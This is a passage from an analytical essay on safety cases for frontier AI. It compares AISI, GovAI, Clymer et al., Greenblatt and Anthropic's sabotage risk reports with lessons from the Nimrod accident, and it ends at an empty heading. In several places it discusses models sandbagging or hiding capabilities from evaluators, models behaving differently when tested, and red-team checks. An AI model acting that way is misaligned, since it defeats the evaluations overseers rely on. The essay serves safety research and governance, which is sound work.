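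The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began its work on safety cases without referring to accidents. In *Safety cases at AISI*, Irving (2024) takes his definition from the MOD's Defence Standard 00-56. He asks for searches for "countercases", or arguments that a system is not safe, and for red teams, which try to break the safety measures. He adds that a failed attack is good evidence only if there is also an argument that the attackers were capable and had reason to try hard, so a safety case would have to include that argument. A later AISI post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describes a writer sending a safety case to a red team, which can reject it or pass it to a decision-maker. The post cites earlier literature to show that safety cases are widely used, but it also names no accident.

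In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present an inability argument about cyberattacks. They cite neither Haddon-Cave nor Leveson, yet their template includes defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false. It also requires a claim that the developer has identified all the major areas of risk, and they mention Leveson's method, STPA, as one way to support that claim, without naming her. They cite Bloomfield and colleagues (2021) for the idea of defeaters, and credit that work, a set of safety case templates for autonomous vehicles, with influencing their structure.

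*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the University of York, makes the most use of the Nimrod Review. It criticises the AI proposals for departing from established practice, and cites Haddon-Cave's review for the term "paper safety" and for ordinary facts about safety cases, such as their introduction in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It does not cite Leveson. The paper's own example of a safety argument makes a structural change by including claims about what developers did during development, as well as at and after release. This change is only partly due to the Nimrod Review, which supplies the name of the failure the researchers want to avoid. The idea of a through-life safety case comes from the MOD's standard and from other work at York.

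| Authors | Date | Accident sources cited | Purpose of the citation | Degree of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | 2024 | Haddon-Cave; Leveson (2011, 2020) | Warning that reviewers miss gaps; limits of testing | Process change |
| Irving | 2024 | None | None | None, but asks for searches for counter-cases |
| Buhl and colleagues | 2024 | Haddon-Cave; Hopkins; Leveson (2011, 2012); Kelly (2017) on accidents of the 1960s to 1980s | History of the method; charge of false assurance; need for capable reviewers | Process change |
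| Goemans and colleagues | 2024 | "Has the safety case failed?"; Wassyng and colleagues | List of sectors that use safety cases | None, but has written objections |
| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues | 2025 | None | None | None, but has a red team that can reject |
| Feakins and colleagues | 2026 | Haddon-Cave | History of the method; paper safety; purpose of risk cases | Structural change |

Counting citations is a poor way to measure what AI researchers have learned from accidents. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. cite the accident literature and mostly propose better review. Neither Irving nor Goemans et al. draws on that literature, but both ask developers to add new claims to the argument. An AI researcher can reach the same idea through experience with red teams or the literature on autonomous vehicles, so a proposal's resemblance to Haddon-Cave's advice does not show that the Nimrod accident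 influenced it.

Other work from these years also takes methods from the older industries. Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries for use at AI companies. According to Goemans and colleagues, Khlaaf (2023) set out a risk assessment framework and tried to harmonise the terminology of AI assurance, and Wasil and colleagues (2024) surveyed the technical and operational evidence that could support a safety case. Feakins and colleagues examined thirteen documents on AI safety cases and found that all of them draw on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. The thirteen include Anthropic's 2024 sketches for AI Safety Level 4, one of the tiers in its safety policy, and *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which argues that safety cases can help companies keep the safety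 commitments they have made to governments. However, "in some form" is an easy standard to meet, since Goemans and colleagues' list of sectors would have been enough on its own.

Later authors can also learn about safety cases from earlier AI papers instead of from aviation or nuclear power. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites Clymer and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues, Goemans and colleagues, and Irving. Feakins and colleagues note that two prominent international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, define safety cases by reference to Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. The choice of lessons in those two papers therefore matters more than a count of documents would suggest.

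A paper can repeat the lesson of an accident without mentioning the accident. When Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator might receive a risk case from a third party, they cite Clymer and colleagues for the idea. That sentence doesn't mention Haddon-Cave, who first proposed risk cases, though readers can find him by following the reference. Otherwise, they will learn that risk cases reduce confirmation bias, but not how thoroughly the bias spoiled the work on a real aircraft, or that Haddon-Cave wanted several other reforms to accompany risk cases.

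### Accidents as precedent and as warning

Authors cite accidents either to support safety cases or to warn about them. They tend to cite Piper Alpha in support, because it is part of why British regulators came to require safety cases. The Nimrod accident serves as a warning because it happened after engineers had written a safety case. The phrase "lessons from accidents" in a proposal may refer to either use.

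Buhl and colleagues cite Leveson's 2011 paper twice in one paragraph, first for history and then for criticism. They first cite it, without mentioning that she opposes relying on safety cases, to say that companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following specific design rules. Citing Kelly, they then say that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people questioned these rules because they did not encourage developers to assess their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. A few sentences later, they cite Leveson among the critics who say that safety cases give false assurance.

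This history is roughly right but simplified. It fits the offshore industry, where safety case regulations followed an inquiry into a disaster, better than nuclear power, where the licensing law dates from 1965 and so cannot be a response to accidents in the following two decades. Even for offshore oil, an accident under the old rules shows that those rules failed, but not that a safety case would have prevented it. Similarly, the loss of Nimrod XV230 does not show that detailed rules would have saved the aircraft.

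Buhl and colleagues state the criticism openly and return to it. They concede that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases and warn that using them may be inadvisable if nobody solves the problems of method and review. Their paper is the clearest example of one source used first as a precedent, then as a warning, and finally as a reason for a specific change.

Goemans and colleagues support their precedents for safety cases with two works whose titles question the method. They write that nuclear energy, offshore development, aviation, railways, software and autonomous vehicles have used safety cases, and give six references. The reference for offshore development is a 2010 conference paper by Fitzgerald, Breen and Patrick titled "Has the safety case failed?" The reference for software is an article in which Wassyng and colleagues ask whether there is a case against safety cases.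 Goemans and colleagues mention neither question. Both works are fair evidence that the sectors use safety cases, which is all Goemans and colleagues claim, but their list gives the impression that the practice is settled in all six industries.

The opening of Clymer et al. has a milder version of the same problem. It introduces the safety case as a method used in six British industries and cites a comparison by Sujan et al., but omits the doubts about the method which that comparison reports. The warning appears later, in the recommendation about risk cases.

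Irving, Buhl and colleagues, and Feakins and colleagues all use the MOD's definition of a safety case. The last two cite the 2007 edition of Defence Standard 00-56, which the ministry issued after the loss of XV230 but before Haddon-Cave reported. Borrowing the wording is acceptable, since the British military still uses it. But it describes what a good safety case achieves, so a paper that borrows only the definition leaves out what the MOD later learned about how people fail to achieve it.

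### The argument from precedent

Citing other industries is only useful if their experience is relevant to AI. Feakins and colleagues try to state the reasoning that Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues rely on. In outline it goes:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries have useful techniques that people can transfer to frontier AI.
3. So AI developers should use safety cases.

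Feakins and colleagues add that if AI researchers do not transfer any of the relevant techniques, the second step contributes nothing to the argument and the conclusion is unsupported. Developers could still present evidence when they release a model, but Feakins and colleagues think they should then call it something else.

The condition is the strongest part of their criticism. Any good record safety cases have comes from applying the whole practice throughout a system's life. A company that adopts only the name and the tree diagram cannot claim that record, and neither could the Nimrod project.

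The first step is weaker than it looks because it shows only that industries have used safety cases, not that the safety cases worked. Feakins and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that both papers rely on the industries having used the method "successfully". The evidence of success is mostly practitioners' opinion, and the Nimrod had a safety case too. Anyone who argues from precedent should therefore include accidents that happened under safety cases, and ask what the successful projects did differently.

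It is also doubtful that the two AI papers depend on precedent as heavily as this reconstruction suggests. Clymer and colleagues start from a different problem. Researchers and legislators were asking AI developers for evidence of safety, but nobody had said in any detail what that evidence should look like. Buhl and colleagues give a longer argument of their own, comparing safety cases with specific rules. They list conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases:

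- Experts cannot say with confidence which precise actions would make the risk acceptable.
- Rules are difficult and slow to change once they exist.
- Developers know much more about their systems than regulators do.
- The activity poses a high risk.
- Few developers would have to comply, and they can afford to.

They think most of these are likely to hold for frontier AI, but they consider high risk only possible because experts disagree about it. This argument could be sound even if no industry had written a safety case, so the objection from Feakins and colleagues weakens it less than it weakens the reconstruction.

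Buhl and colleagues still rely on precedent when they cite studies of safety cases in other industries to show that a written argument exposes flaws in reasoning and helps people discuss disagreements. Those studies are weaker evidence for AI if its developers practise something quite different. Buhl and colleagues' condition about knowledge also creates a problem, since a regulator who knows much less than the developer will struggle to notice what the developer left out. They recognise this, which is why they put so much weight on building a capable review body.

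### Which parts of the older literature transfer

Goemans and colleagues are more sceptical about the second step. They write that the broader literature on safety cases offers "only a foundational methodology" and does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. If they are right, the argument from precedent supports little more than the use of structured arguments. They say this briefly in a review of related work and give no examples there of a technique that failed to transfer, but their own template and the other proposals suggest where the difficulties lie.

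Buhl and colleagues, citing Koessler and Schuett, say that many known risk assessment techniques are hard to apply to AI models because the models are opaque and people can use them for almost anything. An engineer can list the pipes in a Nimrod's fuel system and say what each one is for, but there is no comparable list for a frontier model. A safety case for general release also has to cover uses that the developer never intended.

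Another difference is that somebody may be trying to defeat an AI system's safety measures, whereas fuel reaches a hot duct only by accident. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a question that the developer forgot to test, and the model itself might behave differently when it is being evaluated. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers for mixing safety cases with security cases, which deal with attackers. They note that engineers have historically kept the two separate and that moving from one to the other creates practical problems. This point also supports Goemans and colleagues, because an AI developer needs to cover accidents and attacks together, and the older safety literature mostly covers accidents.

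A third difficulty is setting numerical risk thresholds. In an example of what an AI safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. Such thresholds are customary in other industries, but Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to use qualitative objectives. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a threshold in their template because nobody can yet measure the risk from frontier AI reliably enough to compare it with one. They think linking test results to a precise threshold would suggest rigour that does not exist. The Nimrod safety case supports their caution, since it gave a precise leak rate for the fuel couplings that was badly wrong.

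Feakins and colleagues accept part of this. They think many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to frontier AI, and that formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system, probably won't work on large neural networks. But they think other techniques have counterparts in AI. Engineers in several industries assign a system a Safety Integrity Level, a target for how much a safeguard must reduce risk, and AI companies already set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. Engineers also keep hazard logs, and AI companies publish system cards that describe a model's risks and what the company did about them.

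These comparisons vary in quality. A Safety Integrity Level follows from a risk assessment and usually from an industry standard, while each AI company sets its own levels under a voluntary commitment. Feakins and colleagues also note that safety engineers have long had reservations about Safety Integrity Levels, so using the technique for AI would raise some of the same disputes. A system card resembles a hazard log only if someone uses it to track each hazard until it is dealt with. Recording a number and a status for each hazard does not ensure this. The Nimrod's hazards had both, and the project team closed H73 by giving it a rating.

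Feakins and colleagues also observe that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. This is the point where AI differs most from older technologies. They suggest handling it with the British regulatory requirement that companies reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But ALARP cannot set a stopping point if severity is infinite. If a measure lowers the probability of a harm by Δp and the harm has severity S, the expected benefit is Δp × S. When S is infinite, so is the benefit of any measure that lowers the probability at all, and no finite cost is ever out of proportion to it.

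Other industries avoid this problem by combining the principle with limits on risk. In the usual scheme, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, risks above an upper limit are not allowed, risks below a lower limit need no further action, and for risks in between, the company must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce them. An AI regulator could copy the whole scheme, but it would need an upper limit and a way to tell whether a model exceeds it. Goemans and colleagues say that comparison cannot yet be made numerically.

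Some disputes are about what the older practice was. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators turn parts of safety cases into hard standards where they can, because clear requirements are more objective than general guidelines. Their example is an aviation standard for how accurately a navigation system must estimate its position. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to a flexible, goal-setting approach and should not be turned into rules. Clymer and colleagues have the stronger argument, because Cullen and Kelly both favoured combining safety cases with rules or standards. The danger is in setting standards before anyone knows which requirements make an AI system safer.

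Some techniques transfer to AI better than others, but the warnings still apply to AI developers. The failure rate of a fuel coupling is specific to that part, but the failures in the Nimrod safety case were mostly human. People at AI companies could fail in similar ways, especially under strong commercial pressure to release models. Goemans and colleagues recognise this when they warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, so that it looks less dangerous.

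AI researchers have also reached the warning about confirmation bias by thinking about their own field. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects that writing safety cases would harm researchers' thinking because they would be arguing that a model is safe. His prediction is essentially Leveson's objection, and Feakins and colleagues remark that he is repeating a well-established debate in safety engineering, whether or not he meant to.

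Goemans and colleagues consider it perhaps the central problem for frontier AI safety cases that a developer can hardly ever be sure of having identified all the relevant ways a model could cause harm, because models are opaque and open-ended. They present this as a difficulty of AI. AI does make it worse, but Leveson makes the same complaint about omitted hazards, in the literature that Goemans and colleagues doubt will transfer to AI.

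## Reviewing a risk case beside the safety case

The risk case is the only remedy from the Nimrod Review that AI researchers have adopted by name. Haddon-Cave meant it as a reformed safety case that the people responsible for an aircraft would write themselves. In the AI literature it has become a second document in which outside experts argue against the developer's safety case.

### What Haddon-Cave proposed

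Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats his six recommendations on risk cases in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a lecture to the nuclear industry. Each type of aircraft should have one concise, through-life risk case, owned by the regulator. The regulator or the armed services should write it instead of contractors, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. He chose the name "risk case" because he thought the document should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

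Haddon-Cave's last recommendation was to change the definition of a safety case. The MOD asked for a compelling argument that a system is safe, while he wanted "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He agreed here with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who held that no system is absolutely safe and that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and show where more work is needed.

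The new definition matters more than the new name. A team arguing that the Nimrod is safe can treat an incomplete hazard assessment as a minor outstanding task, but to confirm that every risk is ALARP, it needs to know how big each risk is. BAE Systems had not put hazard H73 in any risk category when it handed over its work. However, the new definition no longer requires a structured argument or a body of evidence, and the word "confirmation" fits poorly with the review's criticism of confirmation bias.

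A risk case of this kind still ends with the conclusion that the aircraft may fly, and nobody has the job of writing a case against flying it. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted better-informed authors more than opposing ones, and he cited testimony from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector said that hiring consultants to write safety cases had been "completely ineffective".

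### A trial with two documents

Clymer and colleagues were more worried about the reviewer, who might not notice what a safety case leaves out. Their recommendation to review a risk case as well would put AI systems "on trial". The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a safety case. It argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%.
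2. A group of outside experts writes a risk case, which sets out how the system could cause a catastrophe.
3. The two sides answer each other, ideally several times and partly in person.
4. The evaluators decide on the basis of both documents.

The model for the third step is the advisory committee meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where experts discuss medical products. Clymer and colleagues single out four features to copy: the members are outside experts, the public and other organisations can often take part, the discussion goes on the public record unless it involves sensitive intellectual property, and there is a formal vote. The task of opposing the product isn't among these features and comes from the proposal's comparison with a trial.

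They also suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations and create incentives for other outside experts to take part, so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. This is probably the most useful detail in the proposal, because regular paid work would help end the shortage of critics that Kelly complained about.

Under Clymer and colleagues' definition of a safety case, the developer has to show that the risk is below the threshold. The comparison with a trial could mislead an evaluator about this burden of proof. In a criminal court, the defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case, and an evaluator who reasoned the same way would treat a weak risk case as evidence that the model is safe. If the threshold is 0.1%, however, the risk case does not need to show that a catastrophe is likely. One credible scenario with a probability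 of 1 in 500 would put the risk above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues do not spell this out, so a regulator who adopted their scheme would have to.

Having outsiders write the risk case creates another difficulty. Haddon-Cave wanted maintainers and operators to contribute because they knew the aircraft, whereas Clymer and colleagues want outsiders because they are independent. No one involved in the Nimrod project had both knowledge and independence. The mechanics at RAF Kinloss knew about the fuel leaks but did not know that the safety case existed, and QinetiQ was independent but had not read the reports. An outside team may do no better than QinetiQ did if it cannot test the model or question the engineers who built it, and the recommendation covers the team's funding but not this access.

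### What the Ministry of Defence rejected

Feakins and colleagues object to this borrowing, arguing that Haddon-Cave designed risk cases to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that authorities such as the MOD reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

The first objection is historically correct, since Haddon-Cave wanted a single document for each aircraft type, but it is a weak reason against having two. A team that keeps its incentives and only renames its document will probably go on looking for reassurance, while a separate team with the opposite task has less reason to. Clymer and colleagues could have used this argument to justify departing from Haddon-Cave's idea, but they go straight from describing it to recommending their own.

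For the second objection, Feakins and colleagues cite a report by the Health Foundation, a British charity, and a 2017 article by Rae and Alexander. The ministry's own replies are more complicated. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* sets each recommendation beside the Defence Secretary's reply from 2009, an update from the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), and the panel's own comments:

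| Haddon-Cave's recommendation | The MOD's reply in 2009 | Position by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| One concise, in-house risk case for each aircraft type | Agreed in principle, but kept the term "safety case" | New guidance in force; the panel did not check in detail whether safety cases had become slimmer |
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | Rejected | Old name still in use |
| The regulator owns the risk case | Agreed in principle, but the regulator would only check and audit it | The regulator audits safety cases and does not own them |
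| The regulator or services write it, not industry | Agreed in principle, but manufacturers still supply the initial design safety case | New regulations in force |
| Maintainers and operators have a major role | Agreed that they should have a role | More involved than before, with progress still to make |
| Define it as confirmation that risks are ALARP | Accepted for military aviation | Included in the regulations |

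The MOD rejected only one of these recommendations outright, the change of name. It thought a new term would cause confusion, because people across defence and civilian industry already understood the old one, and that it could achieve the same aim without the change. It accepted most of the rest, though often with reservations. The MOD's response isn't evidence against Clymer and colleagues' version, because Haddon-Cave never asked the ministry to consider a second document from an opposing team.

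Feakins and colleagues describe the long-term result more accurately. The MAA's current manual still defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace that wording with his definition of a risk case, and the MOD agreed in 2009, but the manual does not use his definition.

Feakins and colleagues raise the matter because the recommendation has become influential. They say that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, cites it directly, although Clymer and colleagues discuss it only briefly. The report's 2025 edition lists John McDermid among its many contributors, so at least one of them knew the original proposal well.

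### Whether the risk case changed the safety argument

Clymer and colleagues base their own method for writing a safety case on an older engineering technique, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. Engineers who use it go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail, and work out what would follow. On the Nimrod, a fuel coupling could leak, and the fuel could then reach a hot duct. Clymer and colleagues adapt this to what they call a macrosystem, meaning all the AI models, other software and people that a developer wants to deploy together. The method has six steps:

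1. Define the macrosystem, and the setting in which the developer wants to deploy it.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "It won't cause a catastrophe" becomes a set of narrower claims, such as that the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, will not leave the company's server.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems. One subsystem might be an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its output.
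5. Identify how each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and argue that this is unlikely enough.
6. Do the same for subsystems acting together.

The last step addresses part of Leveson's complaint about methods that examine parts separately, since subsystems may be dangerous only in combination. But none of the six steps includes the risk case. The developer chooses the unacceptable outcomes in step 2 and uses the later steps to argue that they will not happen. If the developer leaves out an outcome, none of the later steps will add it. The outside experts could raise it in their risk case, but the developer could complete all six steps without answering them.

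Clymer and colleagues include a check on the search for dangers in their inability arguments. The developer has to claim that its red team is nearly as good as hostile users, and the AI systems themselves, at finding ways to cause harm. They accept that red teams will always miss some, so the developer also has to consider who might misuse the model and with what resources, and to show a margin of safety, for example by testing whether the model also fails at easier versions of the dangerous tasks. The Nimrod safety case made no comparable claim about the quality of its search. Clymer and colleagues justify the check mainly by the rapid progress in tools that people build around models, without reference to the Nimrod.

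A regulator could turn the idea borrowed from Haddon-Cave into a structural change by adding a seventh step, in which the developer lists every scenario in the risk case and answers each one with evidence. Evaluators would then see any unanswered scenario as a gap in the safety case.

### Greenblatt's risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases would distort researchers' thinking, wants AI companies to publish a different kind of document. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, describes a risk report as a collection of all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, now and in the near future. It would cover:

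- whether the company kept its safety commitments, and how effectively
- incidents, including misbehaviour by models, security breaches and mistakes that could matter later
- interviews with employees about the risks they see
- risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out.

The writers would have to judge which evidence is important, but they could leave out an estimate of the overall risk. In a risk report on the Nimrod, the hazards that BAE left open and unclassified would belong under the last item, where a reader would look for them. BAE could still have concealed how many there were. Greenblatt concedes that people writing a risk report would also feel pressure to play down problems.

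His argument rests partly on the prediction that a company unable to write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, so its researchers would come under pressure to write a flattering one. He also gives the main argument against his view. Evidence about these risks will be sparse, and companies can hide it or decline to look for it. The natural public response is to ask a company to pause if it cannot argue for safety, but to let it continue if the public learns only that there is no compelling evidence of danger. A risk report therefore seems to give up the principle that developers must prove their systems safe.

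Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs to developers, but he doubts that a missing or poor safety case would persuade anyone to take strong action. He wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He also suggests they might include a safety case, along with criticism of it, in the risk report.

Which side is right depends mostly on whether someone can refuse permission. The MOD could ground the Nimrod, so a finding that nobody could show H73 was ALARP would have forced a decision. Where no authority can stop a release, a failed safety case has no automatic consequence, and the evidence in a risk report may be more useful to outsiders. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly argues that safety cases look quite different if someone evaluates them and a bad one delays a company's research.

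Greenblatt also suggests how the writers could be both knowledgeable and independent. Ideally, they would be outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees but do not answer to its managers. Other outside groups would review the report and check what the company had removed before publication. He warns that staff might share less bad news internally if they expected to read it in a public report.

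Greenblatt's proposal is closer to Haddon-Cave's than the trial model is, because it produces one main document that starts from the risks and draws on what insiders know. However, it does not require a conclusion, whereas Haddon-Cave's risk case must confirm that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Greenblatt does not mention Haddon-Cave or the Nimrod.

### Anthropic's risk reports

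Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a document of roughly this type in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. An internal team and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and endorsed this assessment, with some doubts about the argument. The report was a rehearsal, since the company's safety policy required an "affirmative case" only for more capable models, and Anthropic noted that nothing in the policy yet depended on the result.

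Bowman and colleagues say they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, when they only wanted to describe the level they saw. Their reason concerns the strength of the conclusion, whereas Haddon-Cave and Greenblatt were concerned with how the task affects the people who write the document. The announcement does not refer to Haddon-Cave, Leveson or any accident.

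Apart from its name, the report has much in common with a safety case. Bowman and colleagues say that it roughly represents the affirmative case in the policy, and Bowman later gave a talk about it titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, set out numbered claims with the evidence below each. One claim concerns an assessment that found no coherent dangerous goals in the model. The next is that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. The second claim supports the first, a structure that a safety engineer would recognise. The MOD accepted most of Haddon-Cave's changes to the content of safety cases but kept the old name. Anthropic did change the name, though its reports still use much of the older form of argument.

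The Nimrod safety case had almost no effect on how anyone ran the aircraft. The pilot did avoid that fault. Bowman and colleagues report that writing and reviewing the document led them to revise their account of how a model might cause harm. The work also supported training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The speaker said in the talk that the group had earlier written detailed safety cases for hypothetical models, and that working with a real one changed its focus dramatically.

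Anthropic made risk reports a regular duty when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that approach because a single company that paused might fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic now promises to publish an assessment of the overall risk and its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The policy still calls for a "strong argument" that models will not cause particular catastrophes, but as a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

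Anthropic can publish a worrying report and still go ahead, which is the outcome Greenblatt's imagined critic feared. Its test is also weaker than Haddon-Cave's. ALARP applies to each further safety measure, whereas Anthropic asks whether the benefits of a model as a whole exceed its risks. A very useful model could pass that test even if the company skipped cheap safety measures.

Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy covers only a small number of especially prominent catastrophic risks. Haddon-Cave would have approved of this focus, but perhaps not of the report's 104-page length. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that some risks are conspicuously missing. It proposes a section headed "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain each omission, often in a sentence or two. Reviewers could then see which risks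 the company chose to leave out and dispute specific choices. The section could not include dangers that nobody at the company had thought of, so the report still needs outside readers to look for those. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

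## Objections written into the argument: the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute, put objections inside the safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted outsiders to raise them in a second document. Their 2024 template argues that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Any effect of the warning about confirmation bias on the argument tree should be visible in this template, because it sets out the claims, the evidence for them and many of the ways they could fail.

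### From the objective to the test results

The template uses Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). Each box has a letter (C for a claim, A for an argument, E for evidence, D for a defeater) and a number for its level in the tree. Most of the arguments use decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as dividing cyber risk into types of attack. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with one about something similar, such as a set of exercises in place of a real power station. Either step can go wrong, so many of the arguments have a side-claim, marked with an x, that the parts cover everything or that the substitute is fair.

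Without its side-claims, the main line of the tree runs like this:

- O: the model poses no unacceptable risk overall.
  - C1.1: it poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
    - C2.1: it poses no such risk through conventional attacks.
      - C3.1: it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
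        - C4.1 and C4.2: it scores below a pass mark on exercises in finding weaknesses and in exploiting them.
          - C6.1 and C7.1: it scored below the pass mark in a particular test set-up.
    - C2.2: it poses no such risk through novel attacks.

C3.1 is what Goemans and colleagues call a risk model, a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. Their technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with several weeks and up to $1,000 available. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The developer lists the relevant risk models and tests at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. That is plausible for people, but AI models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

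The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a random string in a computer system and the model has to find it. They are easy to score, since the model either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the model, ideally from experiments with volunteers. If the volunteers give up sooner than a real criminal would, the pass mark will be too low, which errs on the side of safety. Unusually skilled volunteers would make it too high.

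A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers tried hard to draw that capability out. Confirmation bias could do the most damage at this point in the tree, because a tester who gives up early gets the result the developer wants. Claim C7.x therefore states that the testers did not miss any relevant capability. For the most demanding cases, they have to try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of success. They should continue until more effort hardly improves the score. Independent reviewers then get a report and the transcripts. Below C7.x, the template separates two ways to miss a capability. The testers may not try hard enough (C8.1), or the model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging (C8.2).

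### Which objections have answers

The template has eight defeaters, each a reason to doubt a claim:

| Defeater | Objection | Answer offered |
|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | Novel attacks could do harm before anyone notices and responds | None |
| D2.2 | Developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model | None |
| D3.1 | Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security | Work with the government's cybersecurity authorities |
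| D5.1 | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
| D5.2 | Combined scores may not reflect the full range of real ability | The same |
| D8.1 | Other people may keep their best techniques for using models to themselves | Cautious pass marks |
| D8.2 | Further training may fail to bring out an ability, for example because a foreign state has better examples to train on | Cautious pass marks for that example; none where the model is sandbagging |
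| D8.3 | After a sudden jump in capability, a model could hide its abilities even from testers who train it further | Watch for such jumps across a family of models |

The two unanswered objections both concern novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues leave them open deliberately and write that a full safety case should explain how the developer deals with them. That is reasonable in a template, but they give no rule for how an open defeater affects the claim above it. A company could fill in the tree, leave D2.2 unanswered and still present C1.1 as established. Haddon-Cave found that people signed off the Nimrod work in much the same way, with hazards still open.

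One possible rule is that a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported. This is perhaps too strict, because no developer can be sure that it knows about every secret method of attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest two gentler approaches for future research. Developers could rank defeaters by importance, and they could give each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. Probabilities would make weak arguments easier to see. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which is probably lower than a reader would guess after seeing good evidence for each claim.

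The side-claims deal with what the writer may have left out. The developer has to support some of them, such as C3.x, that it chose the right risk models, for which the evidence is outside work on risk modelling or outside review of its own. The template leaves three as assumptions without evidence:

- C2.x: conventional and novel attacks together include every attack that matters.
- C5.x: if the choice of exercises and the pass marks are adequate, nothing else about the exercises needs checking.
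- C8.x: insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to miss a capability.

Goemans and colleagues' definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap, although they consider C2.x true by logic because the two are opposites. They define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and "currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. Some techniques are known to researchers but take so much work that no criminal uses them. These fit neither definition, and a model that did the tedious part could make them common.

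C8.x has a similar problem. The template defines insufficient effort as less than the attacker could reasonably be expected to make. Suppose that a year after release somebody invents an unforeseeable way of using the model, and the model turns out to be far more capable than the tests suggested. By this definition the testers tried hard enough, and the model hid nothing, but the score was still too low. Cautious pass marks would give some protection.

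Readers can find these two gaps by comparing the side-claims with the definitions in the appendix. This is good evidence for Kelly's view that people can judge whether an argument is complete only when it is written down. But labelling something an assumption does not make anyone responsible for checking it, and these assumptions cover the kind of omission that worried Leveson.

### Where the defeaters came from

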